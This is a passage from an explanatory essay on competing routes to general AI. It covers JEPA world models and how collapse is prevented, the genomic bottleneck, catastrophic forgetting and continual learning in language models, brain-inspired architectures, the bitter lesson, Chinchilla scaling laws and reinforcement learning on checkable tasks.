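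The world model should also make predictions at several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. At the highest level, the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. That requires going down to the street and finding a taxi to the airport, and each step breaks down into smaller movements. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements, because the details of the taxi ride are unknown in advance. The higher levels would therefore predict further ahead but in less detail. In 2026, LeCun still described the complete architecture as a long-term vision.

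### How a JEPA works

The proposed building block of the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an input, and a JEPA predicts the summary of the missing data instead of the data itself. Training works as follows:

1. A program takes two related pieces of data, x and y. They might be the visible and hidden parts of a video, or one frame and the next.
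2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a summary. The same encoder or a second one turns y into another summary.
3. A predictor, also a neural network, receives the summary of x and sometimes extra information z, such as the action that a robot took between the two frames. It produces a guess at the summary of y.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the guess closer to the actual summary of y.

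In its simplest form, the loss, which is the error that training reduces, is:

L = ‖ Pred(Enc(x), z) − Enc(y) ‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The network never has to reconstruct the pixels, so the encoder can leave out the blades of grass. But some unpredictable details could matter a great deal, such as which side the ball falls on. The latent variable z can represent the side, with one value for "left" and another for "right". Training has to limit how much information z contains, or the predictor could read the answer from it.

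Because an encoder is free to leave things out, it could produce the same list of numbers, say all zeros, for every input. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the summaries would contain no information. This failure is called collapse. It doesn't happen when a network predicts pixels, because the pixels are fixed, whereas training a JEPA changes the target along with the prediction. In partial collapse, the summaries vary but use only some of the available dimensions.

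### Preventing collapse

One common remedy, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), is to keep a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. This target network produces the summaries that the predictor has to guess. Training doesn't adjust it to reduce the error. Instead, its weights drift towards those of the main encoder:

new target weights = 0.99 × old target weights + 0.01 × current encoder weights

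The value 0.99 is typical, according to *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024). Assran and colleagues used this type of remedy for V-JEPA 2, a large video model. In practice, the slow copy works well at steering training away from collapse, but it doesn't rule collapse out, because a constant encoder would still have a loss of zero. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works. The team that introduced it found that they could remove the slow averaging if the predictor learned fast enough. They suggested that one role of the slow copy is to keep the predictor close to optimal.

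Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, made collapse costly instead. Their method makes two altered versions of each image in a batch, for example by cropping it and changing the colours, and computes two sets of embeddings, Z and Z′. The loss has three parts:

L = 25 · s(Z, Z′) + 25 · [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

The first part, s, is the average squared distance between the embeddings of the two versions of an image. The others are penalties on each set of embeddings:

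v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + 0.0001))

c(Z) = (1/d) Σ C(i, j)², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here d is the number of positions in an embedding, zⱼ is the set of values at position j across the batch, and C(i, j) is the covariance between positions i and j, which measures how much they vary together. The variance penalty v applies when the values at a position are too similar across different images. With a constant encoder, s and c are both zero, but each v is 0.99, so the total loss is 49.5 instead of zero. An encoder could avoid the variance penalty by copying one varying number into every position, but the covariance penalty c prevents this.

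Variance and covariance don't capture the whole shape of a distribution, so a degenerate set of embeddings can still pass both checks. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) therefore proposed a target for the whole distribution. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points densest in the middle, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. If the cloud is stretched, some features have much more influence than others, which is a disadvantage for tasks that depend on the less influential ones. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the isotropic Gaussian minimises the worst-case error when nobody knows in advance what the embeddings will be used for.

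Comparing two distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so their method, SIGReg, does it one direction at a time. It picks random directions a, projects all N embeddings onto each one, and measures how far the resulting numbers are from a standard bell curve:

SIGReg(Z) = average over directions a of T(a·z₁, …, a·z_N)

T = N ∫ | φ(t) − e^(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt

The function φ(t) is the average of e^(itx) over the projected numbers x. It encodes the shape of their distribution, and e^(−t²/2) is the same function for the bell curve. The weight w(t) reduces the influence of large values of t. If the encoder has collapsed, all the projected numbers are identical and T is large. A theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that a cloud which matches the bell curve in every direction is an isotropic Gaussian. The complete loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, so engineers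 only have to adjust λ to balance the two.

In practice the guarantee is weaker, because training uses a limited number of examples at a time. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for partly collapsed embeddings that would pass the test. In batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions, the test accepted 90% of the sets that used only 32 dimensions. Larger batches helped, but checking more directions did not. They also reject the Gaussian target, because real tasks have structure and preparing for the worst possible task may be a mistake. They found that training works better if ambiguous images can have shorter embeddings than clear ones. Complete collapse is now easy to avoid, but researchers still disagree about what good embeddings should look like.

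### Searching for actions

To plan, a JEPA needs a predictor that takes actions into account. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a small one on recorded images and actions, without any rewards. The user then provides a picture of the goal. The system encodes the current image o₁ and the goal image o_g, and predicts the effect of a sequence of actions step by step:

ẑ₁ = Enc(o₁), ẑₜ₊₁ = Pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

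It looks for the actions that bring the last predicted summary, ẑ_H, as close as possible to the summary of the goal:

choose the actions to minimise ‖ ẑ_H − Enc(o_g) ‖²

The search begins with random sequences of actions. The program predicts where each one would lead, keeps the best, generates new sequences similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before it looks again and replans, because small prediction errors add up. The weights don't change during planning. A new goal requires only a new picture, while a reinforcement learner would normally need a new reward and more training.

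Assran and colleagues combined this kind of planning with large-scale observation. They first trained their model on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. It could pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories, but people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks. The higher levels in LeCun's design are meant to find such steps. Long plans remain hard for newer systems too. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) report success on 46.2% of their long tasks.

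### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta (formerly Facebook) after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) attributes his departure to Meta's growing focus on language models. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, started in Paris in January 2026, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alex LeBrun as chief executive. It raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and plans to apply world models first in healthcare, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation.

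In its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company accepts that generative prediction has been "astonishingly successful" for language but says that it doesn't work well for unpredictable sensor data. LeCun goes further and advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. He thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, which is close to Chollet's definition.

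### What text and video generators already learn

The best reply to LeCun is that text contains a great deal of information about the world, and has turned out to be a much better source of common sense and reasoning than he expected. In 2017, he illustrated common sense with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". A reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell which is too large, and LeCun argued that machines would have to learn such things by observing the world. Language models later learned to answer questions like this mostly from text. In 2023, Dawid and LeCun wrote that current systems could not reason or plan, and that language models sometimes gave only an illusion of reasoning. By April 2026, LeCun was listing writing code, passing the bar exam and winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the things AI could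 do.

LeCun complained in 2026 that the same systems couldn't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. How much this matters for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Morris and colleagues consider only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet their standard without any physical skills. By LeCun's standard, learning physical skills slowly is a basic failure of intelligence.

Another reply is that video generators also learn how things move. To produce a convincing next frame of a rolling ball, a model needs some representation of where the ball is going. Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, describe generative models that learn to simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike. These models generate what happens next from the past frames and the player's action, and agents that practise in the simulations need less experience of the real game. This is hard to reconcile with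 LeCun's claim that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with such data.

A realistic video can still get the physics wrong. Chatellier notes that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, struggled with fluids and with objects under varying forces. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) says it is unclear whether generative models capture physical laws reliably enough to help with planning. Generating video also takes much more computation than predicting short summaries, which matters because a planner may have to compare hundreds of possible futures before each movement. The stronger case for JEPA is therefore that it may learn and plan more efficiently, even if generating pixels can also work.

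## The case that brains hold principles today's networks lack

Animals need far less experience than neural networks do, and they keep old skills while learning new ones. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers conclude that brains use principles that deep learning still lacks. They point to the wiring an animal has at birth, the way its memories survive later learning, and the circuits of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

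### Inborn structure

LeCun thinks infants learn how the world works mainly by watching it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks learning plays a smaller role. In *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), he agrees that children can't depend on labels. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to collect as many. But many animals don't have time for much unsupervised learning either. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its biological parents' kind of burrow.

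Zador concludes that evolution did most of the work and that the genome carries the result. The genome can't simply list the brain's connections, however:

Genome: 3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits, or less than 1 gigabyte

Brain: 10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of every connection in such a brain would be roughly 600,000 times too long for the genome. Such a list could fit in the genome of a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, but a mammal's genome has to encode wiring rules instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is an advantage, because rules short enough for the genome are likely to be general. The visual and auditory cortex are wired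 in much the same way, although they process very different signals.

Such rules give learning a structure to build on. A rat is born with a tendency to form place cells, neurons that fire at a particular location, but it has to learn the map of each new place. If rules set up most of the brain's 10^14 connections, Hinton's argument that a person needs about 100,000 pieces of data per second is much weaker, because most connections would not need data of their own.

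Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested the idea in artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had about 600,000 weights. A second network, with about 2,000 weights, represented the genome. It took labels for two units of the main network as input and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the main network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used its output as new starting weights for the main network, and repeated the cycle. After the final cycle, the main network recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% for a fully trained network.

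This shows that a short description can encode a skill. Zador's larger hope was that the bottleneck would produce fast learners, but the results were mostly disappointing. On colour photographs of things like cats and airplanes, a compressed network started at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network at the same level. Starting weights derived from digits even slowed learning to recognise clothes. A test that reused the first two layers of the photograph network to learn house numbers was more encouraging, because the compressed version of these layers worked better than a direct copy.

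### Beavers, squirrels and pretraining

Zador also argued in 2019 that AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first. Language and reasoning appeared very late in evolution, so he thought they might be fairly easy to add once the older abilities were in place. He and his colleagues later turned this goal into a challenge, the "embodied Turing test", in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). To pass, an artificial animal has to interact with the world as well as the real one does. No system at the time was close to passing such a test, which might require an artificial beaver to build a dam or an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

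Language models have since learned to write programs and solve mathematical problems without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse. This is strong evidence against Zador's claim that only a machine "structured similarly to a brain" could match human capacities, at least for capacities that people exercise through text. It is weak evidence about physical skills such as building dams. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton still argues that a body may be necessary for intelligence, because the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent, people and some animals, have one. That premise is true, but those systems are also all made of living cells, so we can't tell from them which shared features matter. Brunton also argues, more specifically, that a body does part of the work of control. The mechanics of a leg can simplify what the nervous system has to calculate,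 and a disembodied model has no such help.

The main reply to the argument from innateness is that AI systems also go through something like evolution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued this in February 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that language models begin with random weights, while a human brain begins with organised regions already connected to its senses. He therefore places pretraining, the initial training on trillions of words, somewhere between evolution and human learning. Zador had already conceded part of this when he wrote that it would be about as accurate to rename supervised learning "supervised evolution", because it does the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime.

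The comparison is loose, though. Even a small language model with 4 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 8 gigabytes, about ten times as much as the human genome. Pretraining passes on a huge number of particular facts and habits, while evolution passes on a compact set of rules for building a learner. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked a related question: why companies spend so much on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or the messaging program Slack if pretrained models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is general ability, as it was when developers trained on the whole internet instead of a narrow set of texts. He may be right, but the comparison with evolution justifies the resources used in pretraining only if the finished model then learns quickly and remembers what it has learned.

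### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks have long tended to lose what they have learned when they are trained on something new. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. It soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one. They called this catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, and training on the new task adjusts them to reduce the new error without accounting for the damage to the old task.

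James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids the problem with two complementary memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly and keeps them separate. It replays them, especially during sleep, so the cortex, which learns slowly, receives new experiences mixed with old ones and can form connections that suit them all. This lets someone learn that penguins can't fly without unlearning what they know about robins.

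Replay works in machines as well. DeepMind's Atari network stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) object that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. They draw instead on the finding that when a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses, the connections between neurons, grow larger and stay that way through later learning. If experimenters shrink those synapses, the mouse loses the skill.

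Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes important weights harder to change. After training on task A, the network learns task B by reducing

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over all weights i

L_B is the error on the new task (B), θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information, measures how quickly the error on task A would rise if weight i moved. Each weight is in effect attached to its old value by a spring of stiffness Fᵢ. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of 5 if its F is 10, but only 0.05 if its F is 0.1, so training on task B mostly changes the weights that task A doesn't need.

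The formula comes from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A becomes the prior for task B, and the method approximates that prior with a bell curve centered on the old weights. The curve is narrower for weights with a larger F.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues created a series of tasks by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits differently for each one. A network trained in the ordinary way forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly. Only penalizing changes according to each weight's importance to earlier tasks allowed both. The team also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. Without the method, the agent's total stayed below 1, so it was never good at more than one game at a time. With the method it learned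 several, although it also had a module that worked out which game it was playing and a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

### Prompts, notes and weights

A finished language model can take in new information without any change to its weights. A fact in the user's prompt influences everything the model computes while it remains in the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. This influence ends with the session. The harness, the software around the model, can save notes and insert them into the next session, but the model has to process them again each time, and anything left out of the notes is lost. A change to the weights lasts and takes up no room in the prompt, but it can damage what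 the model already knows.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare large language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness and the last few moments but form no new long-term memories.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. One fact was that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions required only recall, while others required the model to use the fact, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. When the training data just repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When the data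 contained 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when given the fact in the prompt, although under more lenient grading.

A further test found, surprisingly, that how well the model remembered an old fact depended on how it learned later ones, while the training data for the old fact itself made no clear difference. Accuracy on the old fact was between 44% and 48% if the later facts came with varied examples, and between 8% and 9% if they came as repeated statements. Even among facts on which the model failed every question, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a plain statement of the fact, so some forgetting is a failure to use stored knowledge.

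### Attempts to keep models learning

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) made real progress on forgetting in large language models by tracing much of it to output embeddings. These are the lists of numbers, one for each word or word piece, that a model uses to score which comes next. If the new training text rarely contains a word, its embedding can drift, and the model gets worse at producing it. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and combining it with replay removed 80% in one case. The change has to operate during training, because repairing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

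Another approach trains a model's weights to reproduce what it can learn from its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of a model acts as the teacher and has an expert's demonstration in its prompt. The student copy writes its own answers without the demonstration and is trained to match the teacher's predictions for them. Because the teacher is nearly the same model, the student needs to change less than if it were trained to copy text from another source. One model learned three skills in turn this way and kept the earlier ones. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that a related form of self-distillation increased forgetting and sometimes made the model collapse, as teacher and student amplified each other's errors. A standard reinforcement learning method preserved old abilities better. O'Neill and colleagues found that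 students retained more when trained on their own answers than on the teacher's, though still less than with direct training on varied examples.

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, would change the architecture. They describe an ordinary transformer as having memory at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others in the context, responds to every new word, while the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training. In the brain, rhythms of different frequencies coordinate processes on many timescales. The group's "continuum memory system" has several blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to new information but soon forget it. Slow blocks hold more lasting knowledge, and the model can partly recover from them what the fast blocks have lost. The group built this system into a design called Hope and reports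 promising results on tasks such as learning a new language, but presents its designs as proofs of concept.

The world models described in the previous section can also learn while they act. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) builds on the planning method in which a JEPA predicts the results of possible actions. After each action, the system compares the summary it predicted with the summary of what happened, adjusts a few layers by one training step, and plans again. In simulated mazes with unfamiliar layouts, one version raised the success rate from 53% to 66%, and adjusting a different layer raised it to 79%. The gain was especially large when training data were scarce. For a model trained on 1,000 recordings of pushing a single shape, the success rate rose from 28% to 61%, compared with 44% for a model that was trained on 16 times as many recordings but not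 adjusted as it acted.

NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) introduced this as a world model that keeps learning after training ends, but it does so only within a single attempt. Every new attempt starts from the same pretrained model, so the system never has to prevent new learning from overwriting old. It therefore solves the problem of adapting quickly but leaves the problem of remembering unsolved.

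In the most unusual of these experiments, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model edited its own weights and repaired a damaged copy of itself. This worked only at a large enough scale, so scale might help with continual learning as it has with other abilities. But none of these systems has accumulated months of varied experience and got steadily better at a job, as an ordinary employee does.

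### Does the gap matter?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that it matters a great deal that language models don't learn on the job as people do. He spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. They did these jobs at about five out of ten and didn't improve with practice. Partway through an essay, after enough corrections, a model would start to make good suggestions, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his preferences. His human editors, by contrast, had become extremely good by noticing many small things over time.

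Patel compares using written instructions to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. Each student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The next student, who has never touched the instrument, tries to play after reading the teacher's notes on what went wrong. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. Summaries have the same weakness. The programming assistant Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary no longer included the reason for it. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle.

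The newsletter Interconnects replied that Patel had described "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, the model mainly needs better access to the right information, such as every article a writer has published, with its topic and how well it performed. Amodei replied similarly that a programmer may need six months to learn a large body of code, but a model can read it into its context and start work, so few users of coding assistants complain that the model is new to the company. He thought pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning in context "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses", and saw a good chance that developers would also solve continual learning within a year or two.

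Patel answers that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written memory. Much of what a video editor knows is not written down. Amodei suggested that a model could recover some of this knowledge by studying past edits and audience reactions and asking the staff questions. Context length is also a limit. At 30,000 tokens a day, Amodei's figure of a million tokens would hold about a month of experience, and six months would take more than five million. Epoch AI reports in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* that context lengths have been growing 30-fold per year, but warns that very long contexts could be slow and expensive. Patel noted that users also see models get worse at using the whole of a long context. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem that developers can fix by training on longer contexts.

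The experiment with Zorvathine supports Amodei on facts, since a fact was more useful in the prompt than in the weights. It doesn't settle the question of skills, which the saxophone example is about. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still held that models could not do whole jobs as well as people if they had to rely on notes from one session to the next. The disagreement comes down to how much of a job people can put into words, which varies by job.

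### Other circuits

Deep learning already uses ideas from brain research that work at large scale. Zador points out that convolutional networks drew on the structure of the visual cortex, and that reinforcement learning drew on studies of animal learning. Engineers could add both to deep learning without changing how networks adjust their weights. More radical proposals replace the learning rule or the whole architecture, and their supporters have mostly tested them on small tasks.

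Predictive coding is a theory of how the cortex learns. Deep networks normally use backpropagation, which calculates each weight's share of the blame by sending the final error backwards through all the layers. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this, because it seems to require a return path that mirrors the strength of every forward connection. In predictive coding, each layer constantly predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The activities first settle into the pattern that makes the prediction errors as small as possible, and then each connection changes according to a local rule:

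change in weight = (learning rate) × (prediction error at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

This resembles the rule in Marcus's copying example, but the error is now available at the connection itself. Under suitable conditions, the changes come close to those of backpropagation. That makes the theory more plausible as an account of the brain, but it also means that the rule does not necessarily let a network learn more. An input that is always 0 would still leave its connections unchanged, so Marcus's network would presumably still fail on odd numbers. Predictive coding has matched backpropagation on small image-recognition tasks, but it has been harder to use in deep networks, and the leading language models rely on backpropagation. Predictive coding is most likely to help on future hardware, where local updates could save energy by moving less data.

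Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the research company Numenta, bases his Thousand Brains theory on the uniformity of the cortex. The theory holds that the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns complete models of objects. A model records the location of each feature in a frame of reference attached to the object. When someone touches a cup, the columns for different fingers each produce a guess about what it is, and they combine these guesses by voting.

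Monty, an open-source program, implements the theory. A sensor moves over an object, and each learning module rules out the objects and orientations that don't fit what the sensor has found so far. To learn a new object, a module stores a new model without changing the old ones, which largely avoids catastrophic forgetting and needs very few examples. The main published tests used 77 household objects, mostly in simulation. Hawkins believes that the cortex handles abstract ideas in the same way, as locations in a frame of reference, but Monty has not shown this for language, mathematics or anything else far removed from physical objects.

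The Hierarchical Reasoning Model seemed in 2025 to be a more direct success for brain-like design. It has two connected modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, inspired by the different timescales on which brain regions work. With only 27 million weights, it scored about 40% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 32% on hidden puzzles, still impressive for such a small network.

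ARC Prize then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces part of a system to see how much it contributes. When its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance stayed within about five percentage points of the original. A less brain-like feature, the model's training to repeatedly feed its answer back into itself and improve it, mattered much more. The model also depended heavily on training with many altered versions of the puzzles.

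A successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, still improved its answers repeatedly but used a single network with 7 million weights. ARC Prize (2025) reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 at the time was 54%, from a system that applied a similar cycle of improvement to Gemini 3 Pro, a large general-purpose model from Google.

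## The case that general learning methods and more computation are enough

Many AI researchers think deep learning doesn't need the additions its critics propose. They point out that people have tried to build human knowledge into machines since the field began, and that systems with less built-in knowledge and more computation have usually ended up outperforming those machines. On this view, the way to reach AGI is to use learning methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper, and to build in as little else as possible.

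### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival method that uses far more computation for search or learning.

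Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

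Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a system. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. This contradicts Marcus, who wanted AGI to start with some understanding of time, space and causality.

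The historical pattern is real, but it is better evidence for building in less human knowledge than for building in none. All four of Sutton's examples are tasks with a clear measure of success, and the winning systems still contained some human insight. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should leave out, yet he says modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the symmetry that a shape is the same wherever it appears.

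### What ten times as much buys

Scaling laws gave this view numbers. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a language model's error falls in a regular way as the model grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

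N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The loss L is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The term with N is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many names could follow "My sister's name is", and no amount of training would reveal the right one.

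The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both numbers by ten gives:

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times both: 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Computation grows with N × D, so this improvement takes 100 times as much computation. It removes about half of the loss that training can remove. Chinchilla's average uncertainty is about equal to that of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The number would be 6.1 for the larger model and 5.4 for a perfect one.

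Small improvements in prediction can produce large improvements in ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig give an example from research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. On arithmetic with five-digit numbers, small models get everything wrong and large ones get most problems right, which looks like a sudden leap. With partial credit for correct digits, the improvement is gradual. If a model gets each of five digits right 50% of the time, independently, the whole answer is right only 3% of the time. With 90% accuracy per digit, the whole answer is right 59% of the time, and with 99% accuracy per digit, 95% of the time.

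But the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear. Marcus objected in 2022, and again in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. The formula's constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the loss in the example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and E is 1.82. The two estimates of E differ by about as much as the gain from 100 times the computation, so the limit E is not known precisely. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) adds that the formula's predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate to larger amounts of computation.

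The more durable result was about how to balance model size and data. The 2020 work implied that with ten times the computation, developers should make a model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and clearly outperformed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers now often use more than 20 tokens per weight because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

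The need for data limits this kind of scaling. By one of the team's estimates, making the best use of a model with 10 trillion weights would require 292 trillion tokens, almost ten times the size of the text collection that LeCun compared with a child's visual experience.

### Practice with automatic grading

Developers also improved models through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Sutskever describes the basic procedure in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The model works on a problem, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses the score to adjust every step that led to it.

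A simple version compares several attempts at the same problem:

push on each step of an attempt = (score of the attempt) − (average score of all attempts)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training pushes the model towards or away from the steps in each attempt according to its score minus the average. The push is 0.75 for the two correct attempts, which makes their steps more likely, and −0.25 for the six wrong ones, which makes theirs less likely. Over many problems, the model can acquire useful habits, such as checking its results, without anyone demonstrating them. If all eight attempts fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. Pretraining therefore still matters, because it brings the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

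David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

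Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a long attempt may yield only one score, which is why LeCun called it the cherry on the cake. Sutskever expects developers to improve it with value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. But Sutskever thinks value functions would only speed up learning that is possible without them.

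### Longer reasoning, tools and teams

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can do only a little if it must answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more calculation and refer back to earlier results. Silver and Sutton note that a model that can add text to its own context can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use these steps well.

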